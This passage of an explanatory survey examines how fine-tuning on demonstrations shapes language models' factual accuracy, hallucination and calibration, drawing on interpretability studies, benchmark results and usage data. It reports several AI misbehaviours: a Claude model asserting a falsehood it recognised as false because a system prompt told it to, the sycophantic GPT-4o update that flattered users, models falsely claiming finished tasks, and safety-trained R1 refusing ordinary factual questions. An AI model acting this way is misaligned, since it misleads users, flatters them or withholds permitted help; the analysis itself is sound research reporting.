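If tuning changes so little, a good prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens that contains general instructions and three sample questions with carefully styled answers. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. These are the averages:

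| Model | Base model, simple template | Base model with URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral 7B | – | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

With a single example, the largest model still scored 4.62. Eight examples made Llama 2 7B safer but slightly lowered its other ratings. On factual accuracy alone, base Mistral with URIAL scored 4.50 and the SFT version scored 4.29. GPT-4 gave these accuracy scores based on its impression of each response, without checking claims against evidence, so the gap may not mean that SFT damaged the model's knowledge.

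*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) later found larger gaps when it tested URIAL on the two-turn conversations of MT-Bench, which is scored out of 10. Base Llama 3 70B with URIAL scored 7.71 on the first turn and 5.09 on the second, compared with 8.96 and 8.51 for Meta's tuned version. Many of the tuned models in this comparison had training beyond SFT. For the original Mistral 7B, whose tuned version had only SFT, the averages were close (6.67 with URIAL and 6.85 after tuning).

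URIAL succeeded partly because Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalized repetition when generating text. With those settings and no examples, the next version of base Mistral 7B scored 6.52 on the first turn, compared with 6.99 with URIAL. The tuned version scored about the same regardless of the settings. Tuning apparently concentrates probability on acceptable tokens, so even random sampling rarely picks a bad one.

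Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues found that leaving the sample questions out of the prompt and keeping only the answers hardly affected the score, which was 6.94. When they paired each answer with the wrong question, the score fell to 5.04. Fine-tuning on responses without prompts also works surprisingly well, so in both cases the base model seems to need little more than examples of what answers look like.

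Given up to about 50 examples, base Mistral 7B did about equally well on the first turn whether the examples were placed in the prompt or used for SFT. With more examples, only SFT kept improving the model. SFT on single-turn examples also improved second-turn answers, while adding the same examples to the prompt made those answers worse. So SFT taught the model something about conversation that the prompt did not. Neither study tested whether a prompted base model guesses less often than a tuned one.

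### Where the model stores facts

At each layer, a model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares these hidden states in base models, SFT-only versions and the developers' finished assistants. Most of the results below are for Llama 3.1 8B. Its SFT version was trained on the Tülu 3 mixture, a small part of which is human demonstrations.

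To find where a fact is stored, researchers used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France." The model first judged whether each was true. The researchers then ran the false statement again, replacing one hidden state with the one from the same layer and token position in the true statement. If this moved the model's answer toward "TRUE," that layer and token must carry information about the fact. Repeating the test for every layer and token produced a map of where that information is stored.

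The maps for the base and SFT models were nearly identical, with correlations between 0.98 and 1.00 on seven sets of statements, one of which came from the SFT data. Many positions have no effect in either model, which raises the correlations, but the peaks also fell in much the same places.

Du and colleagues then copied hidden states from one model into the other. States from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but states from the tuned model often failed in the base model. The tuned model can evidently still use the base model's representations of facts, but it has also developed new ones.

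In these experiments, the model only has to judge simple statements, which is easier than recalling a fact. Also, if training on new facts weakens a similar old one, as Kaplan and colleagues found, the old fact may stay in the same place but become too weak to determine the answer.

### Which layers change

Few developers publish a model that has had only SFT, but *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compares base and SFT-only versions of models in the OLMo 2 family and of Mistral 7B. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, a measure of similarity between the two versions stayed above 0.98 through layer 56, then dropped to about 0.94 in the last layer. The last layers turn the model's internal state into a choice of token, so this fits the finding that much of what changes is wording.

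Their attempt to show what each layer contributes was less conclusive. When they moved a fifth of the layers from one model into the other, scores on the knowledge test MMLU changed by 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points. They interpret the direction of these changes, but differences that small could easily be noise.

Hidden states can also remain similar after SFT while the features they encode change. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to recognizable things, such as a refusal or a step in a calculation. After SFT on a single task, the hidden states of a small Gemma 3 model were still at least 0.96 similar to the originals, where 1 means that they point the same way, but the similarity of their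 features fell as low as 0.56.

That drop may overstate the change, because the autoencoder was built for the original model and may describe the fine-tuned one poorly. Chopra also started from a model that Google had already trained as an assistant. Still, both figures come from the same hidden states, so whether SFT appears to leave a model "almost unchanged" depends heavily on the measure.

### Directions for truth, refusal and confidence

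A hidden state can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. To find a "truth direction," Du and colleagues averaged the model's hidden states over true statements and subtracted the average over false ones:

t = mean(h | true) − mean(h | false)

If each hidden state had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones, the direction from the false average to the true one would be (2, 0). Only the first number would separate true statements from false ones.

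They tested in two ways whether this direction survives tuning. First, they classified statements from the tuned model's hidden states, using either the base model's direction or the tuned model's own. On six sets of statements, the two directions' accuracy for the SFT model differed by at most 2.2 percentage points. Second, they added or subtracted the direction while the model was judging a statement, to flip its answer between "TRUE" and "FALSE." The base model's direction worked as well for this as the SFT model's own.

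Supervised fine-tuning seems to leave the signal for truth in place. A tuned model may state a falsehood even though its hidden states contain evidence against it. However, the signal reflects what the model has learned, which may be wrong, and there may be no useful signal for a fact the model never learned. The statements in these tests were also simple and unambiguous.

Refusal of harmful requests is different. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts, then removed it to suppress refusals or added it to cause them. The table shows how many of 100 prompts each version of Llama 3.1 8B refused:

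| Test | No intervention | Model's own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts, SFT model, direction removed | 99 | 79 | 99 |
| Harmful prompts, finished assistant, direction removed | 98 | 1 | 95 |
| Harmless prompts, SFT model, direction added | 1 | 100 | 85 |
| Harmless prompts, finished assistant, direction added | 0 | 100 | 8 |

Du and colleagues conclude that the base model's refusal direction transfers poorly. Their results clearly support this for the finished assistant but are mixed for the SFT model. Adding the base model's direction made the SFT model refuse 85 harmless prompts, and removing even the SFT model's own direction left most refusals intact. Training therefore appears to change how a model represents refusal much more than how it represents truth, which may be why the same fine-tuning can affect refusal and truthfulness so differently.

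The study did not explain why tuned models differ from base models in confidence. It examined "entropy neurons," which make a model's token probabilities more or less spread out without changing the tokens' ranking. The base and tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so these neurons can't explain the difference. Training on demonstrations made the largest GPT-3 more certain in a test of pronouns, but the neuron findings don't show how such changes happen.

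Tuning can also strengthen a tendency already present in the base model. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) finds that some attention heads (components that move information between tokens) push Llama 3.1 8B toward a user's stated opinion, in both its base and tuned versions. Among heads in the early layers, the overall trend was for effects to be about a third larger after tuning. The ten heads with the strongest effects in the tuned model had more than twice their original effect, but choosing them that way probably inflates the figure. The tuned model's training also included more than SFT, so demonstrations may not be responsible for the increase.

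### How a model recognizes a familiar name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside Google's Gemma 2 models for a signal that separates names the models can recall facts about from names they can't. A model needs such a signal to abstain sensibly. They asked the base models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between.

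They then searched a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for features that were active on known names but not on unknown ones, or the reverse. The best features separated known from unknown names for all four kinds of name and appeared in the middle layers. One was active on "Yellow Submarine" and another on the invented "Turquoise Submarine." The feature for unknown names was also active more often on songs released after the model's training data ended.

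These features came from the base model, but they also affected the chat model. When Ferrando and colleagues amplified the unknown-name feature, the smaller chat model declined to answer nearly all questions about unfamiliar names, and even one about a famous basketball player. When they removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, the model declined much less often. Amplifying the known-name feature could make the model invent facts about a player who does not exist. The effects were similar but weaker in a larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

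The features seem to work partly by directing attention. The attention heads that fetch facts about a name attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Amplifying the unknown-name feature reduced that attention, even for names the model knew.

The base model appears to have an internal signal of what it knows before it is trained to abstain, and later training appears to connect that signal to whether it answers. Demonstrations that always give an answer would not teach the model this connection. Google reports that Gemma 2's tuning data included examples that encourage abstention, to reduce hallucination.

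The connection was also incomplete. When asked whether it was sure it knew an unfamiliar name, the model still favored "yes." In an earlier Gemma chat model, the best feature the researchers found for predicting wrong answers could tell a wrong answer from a right one about 73% of the time, which is better than chance but would miss many errors.

### How recognition can lead to invention

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a related mechanism in the company's assistant Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a more interpretable copy of parts of the model, traced which features influenced one another, and tested the result by changing those features in the original.

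The model continued with "pickleball" when it was given the start of a sentence about Michael Batkin outside any conversation. But when a user asked in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, the model responded that it could not find a record of him. The conversation format activates a group of "can't answer" features, so the model declines to answer by default. An unfamiliar name strengthens these features.

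For a familiar name such as Michael Jordan, features that represent known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "basketball." When Lindsey and colleagues activated those known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.

The mechanism can misfire when the model recognizes a person but doesn't know the requested fact about them. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the known-answer features, which suppressed the default response, so the model gave a plausible guess instead. When the researchers strongly suppressed the known-answer features, the model eventually abstained. It also abstained without any intervention when asked about Josh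 Batson, a less famous researcher.

If this mechanism is common, a model should be most likely to make up a confident answer when a user asks for an obscure detail about a familiar subject. A test that uses only invented names would miss these errors and make the model look more cautious than it is.

The evidence comes from selected cases in one model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They often had to change features far beyond their normal levels to affect the output, and activating the unknown-name features did not by itself make the model decline to answer about Michael Jordan. Other mechanisms must therefore contribute. The study also did not separate SFT from Anthropic's other training, so it can't show which stage created the default.

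The circuit offers a plausible explanation for how demonstrations teach guessing. If a labeler answers a question about a name the model does not recognize, SFT raises the probability of an answer when the "can't answer" features should prevent one. Enough of these examples could weaken the link between an unfamiliar name and abstention, while "I don't know" responses to the same questions would strengthen it. Kang and colleagues saw this pattern in models' answers when they changed the training responses to unfamiliar questions. Testing the explanation would require tracing the same features in models trained on each version of the data.

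## Observations of deployed assistants and their users

The experiments so far tested models on questions researchers chose. In everyday use, the harm from a false answer depends on what people ask and whether they can check the reply. People now seem to ask assistants for facts much more than they did when labelers wrote the InstructGPT demonstrations. Today's best models also contain far more factual knowledge than the best models did then, but they have gone through so many kinds of training that their scores are weak evidence of what demonstrations contributed.

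### From drafting to asking

In the InstructGPT period, 45.6% of the prompts customers sent to OpenAI were requests to generate text, and 12.4% were open questions, which come with no text to answer from. In the WildChat logs of 2023 and 2024, writing was still the main use, and about 6% of opening requests were for factual information.

Economists at OpenAI and Harvard studied about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Study*, the share of messages seeking information rose from 14% to 24% within a year. The share for writing fell from 36% to 24% over about the same period.

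The comparison with InstructGPT is loose. OpenAI's early customers were mostly developers, and labelers sorted their prompts by hand. The later study covered only consumer plans, used different categories, and relied on automatic classifiers so that no person read the messages. The rise from 14% to 24% is better evidence of a change, since it comes from one product and one set of categories.

That category also leaves out many requests that need facts. The economists counted how-to advice and tutoring as "practical guidance," and tutoring alone made up about 10% of messages, according to National Review. A broader measure sorts messages by purpose. "Asking" means seeking information or clarification to inform a decision, and "doing" means having the model produce something. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that 49% of messages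 were asking, 40% doing and 11% expressing.

At 2.5 billion messages a day, the 24% that seek information amount to 600 million. If 1% of the answers to these were false, ChatGPT would give 6 million false answers a day. At the earlier share of 14%, the same traffic and error rate would produce 3.5 million.

Errors in these answers are also harder to notice. Someone who asks for a polite email can tell whether the draft is polite, but someone who asks which of two medicines causes drowsiness usually doesn't know the right answer. The economists found that users rated responses to "asking" messages more highly than responses to "doing" messages, but this is only mildly reassuring because users can be satisfied with a false answer.

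The shift could also affect training. If developers collect demonstrations for the prompts users now send, more of those demonstrations will contain facts, so more may contain facts the model hasn't already learned.

### Right, wrong and unanswered

AA-Omniscience tests specialist knowledge and subtracts wrong answers from right ones. In November 2025, the independent testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored only slightly above zero on it. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a score of 67. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the improvement over the year is probably larger than the difference between the two scores.

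The table lists right and wrong answers separately for three successive Fable models. The hallucination rate here is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully right. The shares of wrong answers and the last hallucination rate are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
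| Claude Fable 5 | Original | 65.4% | 22.0% | 12.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Original | 67.2% | 23.8% | 9.0% | 72.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

Fable 5.1 abstained on 6.6% of the questions, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). It answered more often than Fable 5, giving 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per hundred questions. Its net score did not change because the scoring rule weighs errors and right answers equally. If errors counted more than right answers, Fable 5 would score higher.

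Fable 5.2 improved in both respects, though the size of the improvement is uncertain because the questions changed. Its hallucination rate is high for a model that gets only 12% of questions wrong, because it rarely abstains.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon is much more cautious. Its hallucination rate is 4%, so it gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of the questions. But the top three net scores, from 64 to 67, all belong to versions of Fable 5.2. Since Argon scored no higher than 64 with so few errors, it must have answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly and left at least a third unanswered or only partly answered. Fable therefore gives at least 13 more right answers per hundred questions than Argon, and at least 8 more wrong ones. A user who can check the answers would probably do better with Fable, while one who can't has good reason to prefer Argon.

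A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate on the new version, at 8%. On the older version, the lowest rate in September 2026 was 1%, which Artificial Analysis recorded for MiniCPM5-1B, another very small model. Large models can be more accurate but hallucinate more often. Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but fifteenth for avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on its release. The Decoder reports a rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5 and attributes it to the model's tendency to answer even when uncertain.

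OpenAI's own figures are harder to use. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, found that within hours the announcement listed 2% and 9.4% instead, and that OpenAI later restored the original numbers. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the accompanying technical document barely described the test and omitted the number of questions. Astra made fewer errors than Sol in both sets of figures, so the direction of the change is believable. But without abstention rates, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Astra knows more than Sol or just answers less often. On the older AA-Omniscience, Astra's best net score was 44, one point above Fable 5.1's.

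### Following instructions, including instructions to mislead

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports tests of helpfulness in long, realistic exchanges. Mythos 5.1 has the same parameters as Fable 5.1 but fewer safeguards. Two investigator models each tested it in about 2,100 scenarios, producing about 4,100 investigations, and the company scored the resulting behavior on scales of up to 10. Mythos 5.1 was significantly less likely than earlier Claude models to ignore explicit constraints. It also claimed less often to have finished a task when it had not.

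In the audit, Mythos 5.1 misrepresented the contents of files and users' messages significantly less than earlier models did. But on factual questions without web access, it gave more wrong answers than its predecessor, Mythos 5, because it abstained less. The largest GPT-3 also changed unevenly after training on demonstrations, inventing far fewer details about supplied texts but giving few additional useful answers about the world. This resemblance doesn't show a common cause, but it is a reason to report hallucinations about supplied text separately from those about the world, even for the newest models.

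Mythos 5.1 also did worse than other recent Claude models on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Anthropic traces the decline to system prompts that told the model to assert falsehoods, such as that the moon landing was faked. The model's written reasoning identified the claim as false but low-harm, and the model then asserted it. Writing a conspiracy theory may be harmless when the reader asked for it, but a system prompt usually comes from the business running the assistant, and users may never see it. A model that follows such prompts helps the business but is untruthful to the user.

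### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that later training damages calibration is a pair of charts in OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce. They show how closely the model's confidence matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, summarized as the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

The questions are sorted into bins by the model's confidence in its answer. Here n_b is the number of questions in bin b, N is the total, and the last term is the gap between the bin's accuracy and its average confidence. If half the answers had 90% confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other half had no gap, the error would be 0.05.

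GPT-4's confidence was off by an average of 0.7 percentage points after pretraining and 7.4 after post-training. The second figure includes the effects of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much of the increase came from demonstrations. It also concerns the probabilities of answer letters, which chatbot users don't see.

Repeating this comparison on the leading models of 2026 would require their base versions and token probabilities, which their developers generally don't make available. Recent tests instead examine when models answer and when they abstain. Kalai and colleagues, for example, found four leading models overconfident even when the question stated the penalty for an error.

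The AA-Omniscience results allow a rough version of the same check. With a penalty of 3 points per error, Fable 5.1 would have scored about −4 and Fable 5.2 about 43. With a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2 would have scored about −29. The calculation is somewhat unfair to the models, which might have abstained more if the test had stated these penalties. Still, Fable 5.2 would suit a user who wants answers that are at least 75% reliable better than one who needs 90%.

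Some overconfidence occurs when a model is uncertain but its answer doesn't express that. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a "surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Better calibration inside the model would not fix this, since the problem is in how the answer is worded.

### Less writing, more checking

Human demonstrations now make up a small part of the training data that developers disclose. The shift away from them was under way by 2023. Meta collected 27,540 high-quality demonstrations for Llama 2, then found that the resulting model's responses were often as good as the ones people had written, so it moved much of its annotation budget to comparisons between outputs.

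In recent open recipes, such as those for Tülu 3 and Rufus-Air, models write most of the responses, and people or programs filter them. The Chinese company DeepSeek had an earlier model write the non-reasoning responses for its V3 model and hired people to verify them. For its R1 model, released in January 2025, it used about 600,000 reasoning examples, all model-written solutions that had passed a check, and about 200,000 non-reasoning examples.

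This change could help or harm truthfulness. Checkers can remove false claims, but if they look only for errors, they will leave in true claims that the model being trained doesn't know.

Developers can also skip SFT. DeepSeek trained a variant called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with rewards for correct answers to problems that a program could check. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its responses were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore first trained R1 on a few thousand examples, partly cleaned up by human annotators, before applying reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI also applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model in one branch of its OLMo 3 project.

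R1-Zero learned to solve problems without first imitating solutions, but this is weak evidence that the same approach would work for factual questions. A model can't work out a fact such as someone's birthday by reasoning, as it often can the answer to a mathematics problem.

The companies behind the most widely used assistants disclose much less. In 2025, OpenAI described its SFT data only as ideal responses written by people or existing models, without giving the proportions. Anthropic lists public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models among the training data for Mythos 5.1, but gives no details about the model's "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning". Anthropic says that crowd workers choose between responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior. It does not mention them writing demonstrations, but its list of tasks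 may not be complete.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began rolling back the update three days later.

In its account of the mistake, the company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favor agreeable answers, so the model learned to give them.

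The usual measures of helpfulness did not detect the update's sycophancy. OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no release check specifically for sycophancy and went ahead based on the other results.

The fault was in reinforcement learning, since OpenAI blamed the reward signals and did not mention a change in demonstrations. Imitation can also cause sycophancy, as models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained on warm responses became more sycophantic too. But a demonstration teaches a model to agree with users only if its writer did so, while a reward based on ratings can teach this even if nobody at the company wanted it.

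The episode is better evidence about approval than about factual accuracy, because OpenAI did not publish a count of false statements before and after the update, and much of what it described was bad judgment or flattery. But a model that validates whatever a user believes will also endorse false beliefs, and the trial did not reveal this.

### Why released models can't isolate demonstrations

A ranking of released models reflects all the differences between them. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that, among models with downloadable weights, larger ones tend to recall more facts. A developer that improved its demonstrations while building a bigger model could easily attribute the gains to the wrong change.

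The score may reflect more than one model, because Anthropic's safeguards send some of Fable's questions to another Claude model. When testing Fable 5, Artificial Analysis recorded this on about 8% of tasks across its full set of tests. Most were scientific questions, and some came from AA-Omniscience. The score also varies with the amount of reasoning. Fable 5.2 scores 67 at its maximum setting and 64 at a lower one, with the same training.

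Test conditions can make an even larger difference. Anthropic reported a net score equivalent to 57 for Mythos 5.1, while Artificial Analysis reported 43 for Fable 5.1, which has the same parameters. This 14-point gap is larger than many of the gaps between rival models. Anthropic used only the public questions, and Fable has additional safeguards. The choice of questions may not explain much of the gap, because Artificial Analysis found that models scored almost the same on public and private questions in the newer version of the test.

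AA-Omniscience tests what a model can recall, but users' experience also depends on web search, which many assistants can use. Search lets them answer questions on which they would otherwise have to guess or abstain, but it can also introduce errors when the model relies on a bad page. A log of false answers from a deployed assistant would combine failures of memory, search and reading.

Later training can also hide the effect of demonstrations. DeepSeek's R1 answered 63.7% of questions correctly on a Chinese test of short factual answers, fewer than the older V3. DeepSeek says this was mainly because reinforcement learning for safety had made R1 refuse some questions, and that R1 would have scored above 70% without that stage. Someone comparing only the finished models might have blamed the new demonstrations for the lower score.

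Even a complete list of a model's training data would not always show how the demonstrations affected its behavior. A model that learned to guess from its demonstrations and unlearned the habit in reinforcement learning could behave exactly like one that never had it. To tell them apart, researchers would need the version saved between the two stages and another trained from the same base model on different demonstrations.
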